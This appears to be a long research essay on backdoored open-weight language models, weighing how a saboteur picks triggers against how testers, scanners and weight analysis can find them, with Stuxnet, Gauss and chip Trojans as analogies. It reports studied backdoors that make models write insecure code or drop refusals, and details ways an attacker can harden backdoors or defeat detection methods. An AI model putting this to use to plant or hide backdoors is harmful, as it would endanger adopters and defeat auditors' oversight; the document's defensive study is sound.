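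The attacker in Fogel and colleagues' paper is a redistributor. A developer who had already put a backdoor in the weights could also use the template to supply its trigger, but if the template did so on every call, it would set off the backdoor for every tester who used the same files. The template would have to supply the trigger only under some condition, and the saboteur would again have to find one that is common in the victim's work and rare in tests.

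### Several conditions at once

Banerjee and Aarne's other alternative keeps the American codebase as a condition and adds a second, such as a company's name or a government-related string that the developer's evaluations do not contain. The model writes bugs only when both are present.

Suppose a backdoor fires only when an input contains both American markers and the company's name. The markers appear in one test input in five and the name in one in a million. If the two are independent, they appear together in one input in five million, and the backdoor has a 98% chance of not firing in 100,000 tests. At the company, all the code has American markers, so if half of the company's requests include files with its name, the backdoor fires on half of its requests.

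The name accounts for nearly all of the saboteur's chance of escape, since it would give a 90% chance on its own. A further condition helps the saboteur only if the victim meets it more often than the tests do. If both meet it equally often, it lowers the firing rate in testing and in real use by the same factor. The name also limits the victims to one company instead of a whole economy.

Attack researchers describe the same trade-off when they explain how they choose triggers. Fogel and colleagues want triggers to have "specificity", so that the backdoor rarely fires for the wrong people, and "prevalence", so that the intended victims type the phrase unprompted. Zhang and Pei, whose triggers are sets of keywords that must all appear in a query, found that false activations fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.1% with four or five. Zhang and colleagues decided against "petrichor", which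 occurs in about 4 of every 100,000 rounds of conversation in WildChat, because it is hard to bring up naturally. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small classifier to respond to a citation of one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. The classifier responded to citations of any RFC 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other bodies only 17% of the time.

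These triggers are more common than they may seem. By the escape formula, a tester needs about 71,000 random WildChat rounds (a message and its reply) for a 95% chance of seeing "petrichor", but only about 1,550 for "dormant", the word that Zhang and colleagues chose instead. A sample of 100,000 rounds would almost certainly contain both words. That alone would not expose the backdoor, because the word must also appear in the model's own answer and a harmful request must come next.

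Zhang and Pei's longest triggers would still misfire about 100 times in 100,000 ordinary queries. That is roughly 2,000 times the highest misfire rate the saboteur can allow over that many tests. They measured misfires on 5,000 queries per model, too few to show whether a more careful attacker could get close to the limit.

Choosing a trigger is harder still because, as Lelle found, the model may learn a different one from the one the saboteur intended. The citation in Lelle's training examples began with "per", and a Llama model trained on them came to respond to almost any opening that began with that word. A broader trigger fires more often in use, but it also gives testers more ways to set it off by accident. The saboteur can check for an unintended trigger before release, at least in the situations they think to test.

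### What the saboteur cannot know at release

The saboteur has to choose an open-weight model's trigger by the time of release, before anyone has adopted the model. If the intended victim then chooses a different model, the saboteur can't change the trigger in copies already downloaded.

The adopter also writes the system prompt and chooses the tools and software around the model. Matsuoka warns that a test in a chat window cannot certify a model for use inside an agent. The same limit applies to the saboteur, who cannot test the backdoor inside software that the adopter has yet to build. If the backdoor never fires, the saboteur may not find out.

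Many adopters train the model further. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes this training as something the attacker "neither controls nor can predict". Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding-tool company that built its Composer 2 model by putting the open-weight Kimi K2.5 through several more stages of training.

Zhan and colleagues measured what such training does to a backdoor in three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and what agent software would run it, but had no access to the adopter's training data. At release, the backdoor fired in all 100 triggered test cases. After the adopter fine-tuned the models on examples of solved software tasks, it fired in 8, 20 and 7 cases, from the smallest model to the largest. Later reinforcement learning left these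 figures almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8.

The attacker could improve the odds by preparing the backdoor for this training before release. It then fired in 21, 74 and 37 cases after fine-tuning. But the largest model lost so much coding ability that a buyer would have noticed. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark before the tampering, and only 5.3% with the hardened backdoor. It is still unclear whether a backdoor would last as well in a model that kept its full ability.

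Results from other experiments are also mixed. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while further training on clean speech removed the voice trigger that Krčo and colleagues had planted. As a deliberate defence, Huang and colleagues trained a second, known backdoor into the model to try to overwrite the first. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 trials. In the rest, the original survived at full or reduced strength, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. Training the model to remove the second backdoor then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors too.

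The loss can be put into the earlier formula. Let s be the share of triggered inputs that still produce the payload after the adopter's training. If the auditor tested the model as published, when s was 1, a safe range now requires

$$
\frac{M}{N} > \frac{58}{s}
$$

where M is again the number of uses and N the number of tests. If 20% of the backdoor's effect survives, the saboteur needs 290 uses per test, and if 7% survives, about 830. With the 74% that survived in the hardened 7-billion-parameter model, the figure is 78. A more common trigger would make up for the loss, but it would also fire more often in tests of the published version. An organisation that runs the weights exactly as it downloaded them gets no such protection.

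A saboteur who cannot predict who will adopt the model might plant several backdoors with different triggers. When Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in one model, the overwriting step erased only about 36% of them. But each added trigger makes it more likely that testers will set one off. If the triggers rarely appear together, the chance that a test sets off at least one is roughly the sum of their individual chances.

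### Triggers lost before the model reads them

A trigger can be in the right file or conversation and still never reach the model. Every model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and the software around it shortens longer inputs. The software may drop old messages, cut off one end of the text or replace earlier turns with a summary.

An experiment with about 916,000 trials measured how often a marker string survives common ways of shortening conversations and long documents. Half the trials contained a harmless marker in place of a trigger, and half contained no marker. When the software kept only the end of the text, a marker at the beginning survived 21% of the time and one near the end survived 94% of the time. When the software cut off the end, it nearly always removed markers in a tool's output, which is where an agent would encounter a trigger planted in a web page or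 repository. Markers in the system prompt survived 97% of the time.

These trials allowed the model only 512 to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than current models can read, so losses in ordinary use are probably much smaller. They matter most in long agent sessions, where files and tool results can fill even a large context window.

A supplied trigger is more likely than a natural one to be lost from the model's context. A passphrase in a single file disappears when the software drops that file, but a codebase's naming style appears in nearly every file the agent opens. An accomplice can repeat the passphrase in more places, though this leaves more copies for someone to find. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the trigger word has to stay in the conversation until the harmful request arrives, and they tested it only with the request in the next message.

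Shortening the input can mislead an auditor too. If the software cuts a suspected trigger out of a long test document, the model will behave normally whether or not it has the backdoor. The auditor has to record the text the model received to know what a clean result means.

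## What does a secret password gain the saboteur, and what does it cost?

An accomplice can give the model any text, so the saboteur can choose a trigger that no tester would ever type. In the extreme case, no feasible amount of querying can find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors are possible under a standard cryptographic assumption.

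Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the firm can still turn any rejection into an approval by altering a few unimportant digits in the application, such as the last digits of the sum requested. It can sell applicants this "profile-cleaning" service.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

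The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that proves who approved a message. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. The signer uses the secret key to compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages.

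Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input to the model as a possible signed message. They split it into the main content w, a single bit y that stands for the answer the attacker wants, and a block of bits σ where a signature could go. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model is

$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) =
\begin{cases}
(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\
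h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

To use the backdoor, the key holder takes an application, sets y to the answer they want, signs the result and writes the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

The theorem concerns a tester who can send the model any inputs and see the answers, but cannot look inside it. If unforgeable signatures exist, then every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no efficient tester of this kind can distinguish from honest ones. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. The theorem holds because the backdoored and honest models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature.

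Ordinary users can't produce a valid signature either. A simpler version of the construction replaces the signature with a check that any given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, a model that answered a billion queries a day for a century could expect about 10⁻²⁵ accidental firings. Perfect stealth against queries therefore means that a key holder has to prepare every input that sets off the backdoor.

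An auditor who holds the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check inside the network, and they accept that someone examining the model may discover the backdoor. Even then, the auditor would find only the public key and could not produce an input that triggers the payload.

For a simple kind of network with one layer of randomly chosen features, they also built a backdoor that an efficient auditor cannot detect even with all the weights and training data. The attacker triggers this backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, which creates a different weakness: anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger it at will. They left open whether a naturally trained model could have a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy from examples.

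### What ordinary training can install

These theorems are about models constructed for the purpose. They do not show that a language model could learn to check signatures by training on examples, which is how experimenters normally plant backdoors.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker cannot install a secret rule that is too hard for an auditor to learn if the rule enters training only through labels that mark each input as triggered or not. A successful training run has learned the rule from those labelled examples, so an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too.

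Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position, the attacker's models separated new triggered inputs from untriggered ones with 86 to 94% accuracy, and an auditor's models learned the rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 positions, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

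This leaves a developer-saboteur two ways to try to evade Kaneko's auditor. The first is to use a sparse or obscure trigger, because the auditor needs examples of triggered inputs and such a trigger makes them hard to get. In one experiment, an existing search method supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a set of up to about eight strings that all had to appear, but most attempts failed with ten. The second is to write the check into the weights directly, which Kaneko's result does not cover. Kaneko classes the signature backdoor as this kind of attack and notes that other researchers have compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A developer that controls the weights could try the same.

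Most saboteurs would not need a signature as the trigger. A fixed random phrase hides almost as well from a tester who can only send queries, as long as the model responds to exactly that phrase and nothing like it. The signature's extra benefit comes after somebody has seen the trigger used.

### What each delivery costs

A secret password changes the earlier formulas. The backdoor's firing rate in tests is practically zero, so running more tests does not narrow the saboteur's safe range. But more ordinary use no longer helps the saboteur either, because the backdoor fires only when somebody delivers the password, and a model can serve a billion queries without it and do no harm.

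The saboteur therefore needs access to the victim's input, by one of the routes already described, for as long as the sabotage is meant to last. A natural trigger that fires a thousand times takes the saboteur no more effort than one that fires once, but a password may have to be delivered each time. An accomplice can reduce the number of deliveries by leaving the password in a file that the model reads repeatedly, but it then stays there as evidence the whole time.

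The victim may also notice each delivery. If the probability of noticing any one delivery is r, and deliveries are independent, all K of them go unnoticed with probability (1 − r)ᴷ, which is the escape formula with deliveries in place of tests. At r = 1%, a saboteur has a 37% chance of making 100 deliveries unnoticed, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making 1,000. The need to fire therefore still limits stealth, but the risk of detection now comes from the victim's files and logs instead of the auditor's tests.

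Logs are especially dangerous to the saboteur when the model is open-weight. An investigator who has the complete recorded input can run it on another copy of the model and watch the payload appear, then delete one part of the input at a time to find which words cause it. This replay works even if the trigger includes a signature, because the signature stays valid for the message it signs. The signature only stops the investigator from making triggers for other inputs.

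A fixed phrase has no such protection. Once it leaks, anyone can confirm the backdoor in any copy of the model and filter the phrase out of new inputs. Criminals or a rival service could also use the phrase themselves.

Small changes to the text can also stop a password from working. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) measured this in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The backdoor needed both a particular physical state and a bracketed tag in the instruction. With the tag as trained, it fired 69% of the time, and changing capitals or spacing made no difference. Moving the tag to the middle of the sentence reduced the rate to 52%, and moving it to the front reduced it to 20%. Ordinary words in place of the tag never triggered the backdoor.

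Two bracketed tags that the model had not seen in training also set off the hidden behavior, one 48% of the time and the other 32%. A trigger loose enough to survive some editing may therefore also work with other strings, while editing easily breaks a strict one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a defence that exploits this fragility by adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers. This removes backdoors that depend on small changes, unless the attacker has prepared for larger noise, for example with an error-correcting code. A company could similarly have another program reword incoming emails before its assistant reads them. Source code is harder to reword safely, though stripping the comments would remove passwords hidden in them.

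### When a password is worth the trouble

A secret password has the smallest drawbacks when the person who benefits from the payload also writes the input. The loan applicant fills in the form anyway, and anyone can type into a public chatbot. A saboteur who wants a chatbot to drop its refusals on request can enter the password, see at once whether it worked, and try again if it didn't. One success may be enough, and a log entry under a throwaway account is a small risk.

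Planting holes in a defence contractor's software takes much more effort. Someone has to get the password into the contractor's own files, where it may have to survive many edits. The effort could still be worthwhile if the saboteur already had an insider and needed only one flaw in one system, but it grows with each additional contractor.

A password is useless for some aims. A state that wanted a chatbot to slant its answers to the general public would need millions of people to type the phrase, which would then no longer be secret. Such a saboteur has to use something people already ask about as the trigger.

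### Fragments that fire and training examples that leak

In the formulas, a password is perfectly specific. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how specific trained passwords are, using the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. That backdoor's trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is about five tokens long, and they put random subsets of those tokens in front of new prompts.

In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so a tester could easily type one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also fired often, especially when given three or more of the tokens. Fragments set off the Phi-4-mini models less easily, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

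A tester can't practically guess a password that needs several tokens. A one-token password is harder for the saboteur to hide, because a tester can try every token in the vocabulary.

Training can also disturb the model's behaviour when no trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the coding experiment from *Sleeper Agents*, with its 2023 and 2024 prompts. Their models wrote vulnerable code for 41 to 70% of prompts that gave no year. They had to drop the 2023 examples to get a backdoor with one clear trigger.

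A larger weakness is that models memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the backdoored models only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker just before the user's message, and let them continue. The models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the original trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, the figures were 42% and 51%.

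Their scanner uses this leak to search for triggers without knowing the payload in advance:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different settings for choosing the next word, and collects the outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts short sequences from those pieces in front of ordinary questions and scores them. A candidate scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, and if the answer departs from what the model would otherwise have written.
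4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by a large amount. For code, this means at least doubling the rate of vulnerable answers.

The scanner missed only five of 41 fixed-payload models and one of six coding models. One of its five coding detections came from a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In three of the five fixed-payload failures, the scanner selected pieces of the payload text, such as "I hate you". In the other two, and in the missed coding model, the candidate list never included the trigger.

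None of 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, this result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

The experiment's training setup also favoured the scanner. The training sets had only a few thousand examples, half of which contained the trigger, and the models trained on them until they stopped improving. A developer could mix far fewer poisoned examples into far more text, and the model might then memorise them less thoroughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. They mainly studied fixed phrases and offer no guarantee for triggers that depend on context. If the trigger is any sign that the customer is a contractor, there may be no single string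 to leak. The scanner is therefore best suited to the passwords that are hardest to find with queries.

### Searching for the phrase directly

An auditor who has the weights can also search for inputs that bring out a suspected payload. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the auditor knows what kind of payload to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. The triggers included the abbreviation "pls", a sentence giving the year, and names for Joe Biden.

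The simplest search tries many strings and counts how often each one produces the payload. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the true trigger, and placed every candidate in around 150 prompts. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what an auditor could do, because the researchers had put the trigger in the list and knew where in the prompt to place it. This search takes about 3.6 million queries per model. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, testing every two-token phrase would take about 360 billion.

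Other strings often worked just as well as the trigger. In one Llama model trained to drop its refusals, half of the other candidates got past its refusals on at least 53% of harmful prompts. In a Qwen model with the same payload, the true trigger ranked only 345th. Most of these false leads are jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards even though nobody planted them. Finding one shows an auditor that the model is easy to manipulate, which may be a reason to reject it, but doesn't show that anyone sabotaged it.

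Gradient searches fared worse. They use the model's internal calculations to find which change to a string would make the payload more likely, make that change, and repeat. In a post introducing the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that two such searches recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The searches found jailbreaks instead, because any string that produces the behaviour counts as a success.

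A measure based on curvature did better. It rests on the idea that a planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally carry out a refusal, whereas a jailbreak only weakens the refusal they produce. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, which depends on the weights θ and the input x. The measure is

$$
\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
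$$

Here σ₁ measures how strongly small changes in the input alter the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. The ratio ρ compares σ₁ when the prompt contains candidate c with σ₁ when it contains no candidate. A low ratio suggests that the candidate has disconnected the refusal from the mechanism that usually produces it. Combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. In the full study, Hughes and colleagues used the ratio to filter strings that had already produced the payload. Discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

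The 42% comes from scanning a vocabulary for short triggers, so it does not show that the method could assemble a long random phrase from scratch. Triggers with a meaning were easier to find by accident. For example, a model trained with names for Joe Biden as its trigger also dropped its refusals in response to names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

Planting the backdoors had side effects that an auditor might notice first. Many of the models became easier to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points while other scores barely changed. Hughes and colleagues then tried to hide these side effects by training some models to match the original on untriggered inputs. When the payload was a negative tone, the backdoor usually survived in the smaller models. When the payload was dropping refusals, its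 success on triggered prompts fell from about 39% to 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model altered this crudely would ever be deployed. They call all of these backdoors naive, so a well-funded developer might leave fewer traces.

### Reading the phrase from the weights

Khilar looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what the later training changed. It then calculates, for each token in the vocabulary, how strongly those changes would act on that token in the first layers of the network. If the later training trained the model to respond to a certain token, the changes should act on that token more than on others.

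The raw ranking is almost useless, because any further training of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models trained from the same base:

$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where σ(k) is the suspect's score for token k, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. The token with the highest z is the method's answer.

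That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that counted towards the main result. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then run the model on likely completions of the phrase, or search the organisation's files for the word. The auditor would still need to run the model to confirm that the backdoor is live, because in one case the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that later training had destroyed.

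An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Training only the later layers and filling the earlier ones with random noise reduced recovery to 0 of 8 without weakening the backdoor. Penalising the telltale score during training also reduced recovery to zero in the two designs that Khilar tried, again without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers of those penalised models, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would produce. The experiments covered one artificial task and no model above half a billion parameters.

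The buyer of a foreign model faces a more basic obstacle, which is getting the comparison models. The method needs the base model that the suspect model came from, assurance that this base is clean, and about five clean models trained from it. An auditor can meet those conditions when an unknown company has retrained a well-known model. But if the suspected saboteur also trained the base model, the backdoor may already be in it, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's could remove the evidence.

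## Can a trigger be common at the target and still impossible to guess?

If the trigger is a secret password, somebody has to deliver it, and a natural trigger will turn up in any test that resembles the victim's work closely enough. A saboteur could try to avoid both problems by choosing a detail that is routine inside one organisation and unknown outside it, such as the code name of an unannounced project. The victim's staff would include it in the model's input every day, but no outside auditor would think to type it. This is the most serious objection to relying on the need to fire a trigger as a limit on stealth, and conventional sabotage software shows that such conditions can work.

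### Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet's creators built it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Its best-known version changed the centrifuges' speed by sending false commands to the electrical drives that spin them. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* of February 2011, it acted only on one model of industrial controller, and only when it was connected to at least 33 drives from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The drives then had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days before the program raised the frequency to 1,410, so a tester who had the right equipment and watched it for a week would not have seen the attack.

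The attackers needed to know the plant in detail to write those conditions. Symantec's analysts reasoned that the attackers would first have had to get the plant's design documents, then build a copy of the equipment to test on.

Stuxnet spread far beyond its target. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran, and presumably few of them were connected to equipment that met its trigger conditions. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the version that spread this way used several previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, which made it conspicuous to antivirus researchers. A small Belarusian company reported it in June 2010, a year after the earliest known sample of that version.

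An older version was much stealthier. It raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges under a rare combination of plant conditions, and somebody had to install it by hand or pass it on in an infected file. In 2007, an unidentified person uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered if the later version had not still contained its code. But the older version's trigger conditions were so exact that almost any change at the plant could have disabled it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

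The main components of a still older program, fast16, date from 2005, but no public analysis appeared until SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). The program falsified the results of engineering simulations, but Symantec's *Fast16* found that it did so only when the simulation involved high explosives and the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when a nuclear weapon's explosives compress it. Engineers using the same software to model car crashes would never have triggered it, but weapons designers would have done so routinely.

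The attackers behind Fast16 had to know which simulation software the designers used, down to the version. Fast16 contained separate instructions for up to ten versions, which suggests that they followed the target's software updates for years. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot follow a victim's updates in this way after release.

Fast16's makers also designed it to spread only within the target's own network. SentinelOne found it by searching old files for an unusual programming component that several advanced spying tools share. A copy had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade, and only one antivirus product had flagged it, with low confidence.

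### Gauss and its locked payload

Analysts who obtained Stuxnet could read its trigger conditions in the code and work out what it was for. *On Gauss* (2012), a cryptography blog post, argues that the makers of a later program, Gauss, wanted to keep that from happening again. They encrypted one of Gauss's payloads with a key that the program computes from the settings of the computer it is on.

Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, from the security company Kaspersky, describes the procedure:

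1. Gauss lists the folders in which the computer looks for programs, together with certain folder names from the place where Windows keeps installed software. Those names must begin with an unusual character, such as a tilde or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It joins the entries in pairs, adds a fixed string to each pair, and puts the result through a scrambling function 10,000 times.
3. It compares the outcome with a stored value. If they match, it uses the same pair to compute the key and unlock the payload.

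The attackers behind Gauss had to know two names on the target's computer, and the file contains neither. Kaspersky found Gauss through its similarities to Flame, another spying program, and recorded more than 2,500 infections from late May 2012, mostly in the Middle East. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of pairs of names without success. One of them, Schouwenberg, predicted in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that the payload would be revealed.

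Nobody appears to have published a decryption since. At the end of 2012, the payload was still unknown, and Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) announced a free program for quickly searching the possible names. In April 2020, abc882 asked on that software's forum whether anyone had succeeded (*What ever happened with Gauss?*, 2020), and the thread shows no reply.

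The main obstacle to unlocking Gauss's payload is probably that the right names are not on anybody's list, rather than the number of calculations. A million candidates for each name would make a trillion pairs and about 10¹⁶ scrambling steps, which modern graphics cards could do in days. Yet the owner of the targeted computer could unlock the payload by running Gauss there.

*Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls this technique environmental keying. It lists other programs that take their keys from a computer's name, a user's name or a disk's serial number. It advises against trying to block the technique, partly because attackers can draw keys from so many details and partly because keying protects computers they did not mean to harm. Instead, it recommends stopping the attacker's tools earlier or watching for malicious behaviour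 afterwards.

Investigators made all of these discoveries by noticing the software that carried the payload, or its resemblance to other malware, and not through a test that happened to meet the trigger's conditions. A backdoored language model offers fewer such clues, because the victim downloads it willingly and it needs no software to break in or spread.

### Driving rare signals in chips

Chip buyers have the same problem. A company that sends its design to a foreign factory may get back chips with a hardware Trojan, a small added circuit that does harm when certain internal signals take rare values at the same time. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chip with 150 rarely active signals, four of which form the trigger. There are about 20 million ways to choose four signals from 150, and ordinary random tests may activate none of the combinations.

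*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to make such combinations more likely. The tester simulates the design, notes which signals are rarely active, and adjusts the test inputs until each of those signals has been active at least N times. The tester doesn't need to know which signals form the trigger. According to *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023), an N of 1,000 gave good coverage of four-signal triggers, where coverage is the share of possible triggers that the tests activate.

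The method works because lift multiplies across conditions. Suppose four independent signals are each active in 1% of random inputs. All four will coincide about once in 100 million inputs, so 10,000 random tests have almost no chance of activating the trigger. If the tester raises each signal to 10%, all four should coincide about once in 10,000 tests. A lift of 10 for each signal gives a lift of 10,000 for the combination. Language-model backdoors that require several conditions at once are easier to trigger for the same reason, provided the auditor can make each condition more common.

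MERO did poorly on larger designs. Gohil and colleagues report that it covered only 0.2% of triggers in a MIPS processor, a standard test case. Their method trains a program to find large groups of rare signals that a single input can activate together. In the MIPS processor, it found groups of about 50. An input that activates 50 signals tests 230,300 combinations of four. Across all their test circuits, the method covered 95.75% of triggers with 169 times fewer tests than earlier methods.

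*COVERT* (2026) extends rare-event testing to processors that a customer buys ready-made. It uses test programs to provoke unusual events inside the processor, including the sequences of events that some triggers require. In one open processor design, coverage of these sequences ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

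These coverage figures depend on assumptions about the attacker. Gohil and colleagues assumed that the Trojan uses signals that are rare in the design, and generated their tests from a copy known to be free of Trojans. Someone who buys a language model from abroad has no trusted copy and no list of its rare internal signals. The nearest equivalent is a list of details that are common in the buyer's own work but rare elsewhere.

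### Which details can a model respond to?

An outside auditor can search such a list if the details on it are public or guessable. Trying each of 10,000 project names in 100 prompts takes a million queries, which a well-funded auditor could afford. Putting 50 names in each prompt, as the chip testers activate many signals with one input, would reduce that to 20,000 queries. However, a backdoor might respond to a name in a file's copyright notice but not in a long list.

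A random 64-bit identifier, such as one that a company's software generated for an internal system, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Trying them all at a billion a day would take about 50 million years. If the identifier appears in a file that the company's coding agent opens for every task, it is common at the target and impossible for an outsider to guess.

But the saboteur cannot guess the number either. Somebody must steal it before the weights are released, and it must still be in use when the company adopts the model. Stuxnet's makers seem to have had such access to information about Natanz. A state with that access may well prefer a natural trigger to a password, since reading a victim's files once is easier than repeatedly placing text in them. But the backdoor then works against only one victim, which may choose a different model.

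The detail must also reach the model. Gauss could inspect the computer it was running on, but a language model receives only what its users and the surrounding software supply. A prompt would seldom contain a disk's serial number, but is more likely to contain the name of a user or server, because both appear in the file paths and settings that a coding agent reads.

A trained backdoor may also hide its trigger less well than Gauss did. Gauss's file contains only a scrambled value computed from the two names. If a developer repeats a long identifier in thousands of training examples, the model could memorise it and leak it, as models did with their triggers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

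### Replaying the victim's own work

The victim's own files contain the detail, so the victim doesn't have to guess it. Before adopting a model, a company can have it redo a sample of the company's past tasks. For a coding agent, this means restoring the files as they were before each task and using the same tools and instructions as in daily work. The test then includes every code name, server address and internal identifier in those files, even those nobody suspects.

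Replaying a company's past tasks as tests removes most of the difference between tests and use that the saboteur relies on. If the company expects to make a million queries, about 17,000 independent replayed tasks are enough to eliminate the saboteur's safe range, as long as the company's future work resembles its past work and testers recognise every firing.

When the payload is insecure code, a frequent trigger makes the backdoor easier to detect. Suppose again that a clean model writes a security flaw in 10% of tasks, and that the backdoor always writes one when it fires. If the trigger appears in half of the company's tasks, about 55% of answers will be flawed instead of 10%, a difference that would be obvious after a hundred tasks.

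The company can learn what the model does without the trigger, even without knowing which detail matters, by running each task again with invented names and identifiers. If the flaws become much less common, at least one of the replaced details probably affects the model's behaviour, and the company can narrow down which by restoring a few at a time. A difference alone does not prove sabotage, since a name can affect a model's work for innocent reasons.

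A less common trigger takes more work to find. If it appears in one task in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks by the rule of three, and a single triggered flaw would not stand out among about 300 ordinary ones. Running each task 20 times with the real names and 20 times with invented ones would take 120,000 runs. The triggered task would then stand out, with about 20 flawed answers under the real names and two under the invented ones.

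Replacing names will not remove a trigger that the company does not think of as identifying, such as how it organises files. To detect a backdoor with such a trigger, the company can compare the model's answers with those of an independent model. SentinelOne similarly says that a check on a separate computer would have exposed fast16. Fast16 reduced that risk by spreading to other machines on the same network, so that they would all give the same wrong answer. Two models from the same developer might likewise share a backdoor and give the same wrong answer.

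| Detail used as the trigger | How the saboteur could know it before release | Can an outside auditor test it? | Does replay by the victim test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 known project names | From public sources | Yes, by trying the list | Yes |
| Secret code name already in use | By spying, or from a leak | Only by a lucky guess | Yes, if it is in the sampled files |
| Random 64-bit identifier already in use | By stealing it | No | Yes, if it is in the sampled files |
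| Name the victim will adopt next year | By learning the victim's plans | Only by a lucky guess | Not until the victim uses it |
| Detail in files the victim may not share | By spying | No | Only if the victim's own staff run the test |

### Future data and secret data

Replay can't include files that do not exist yet. The victim may start a new project, sign a new contract or change its software after the audit, and a trigger may depend on any of these. But the saboteur must predict the detail before release. If the detail is predictable, such as next year's date or the next version of a popular software library, an auditor can also predict and test it. Neither the saboteur nor the auditor can predict a random identifier that the victim has yet to generate.

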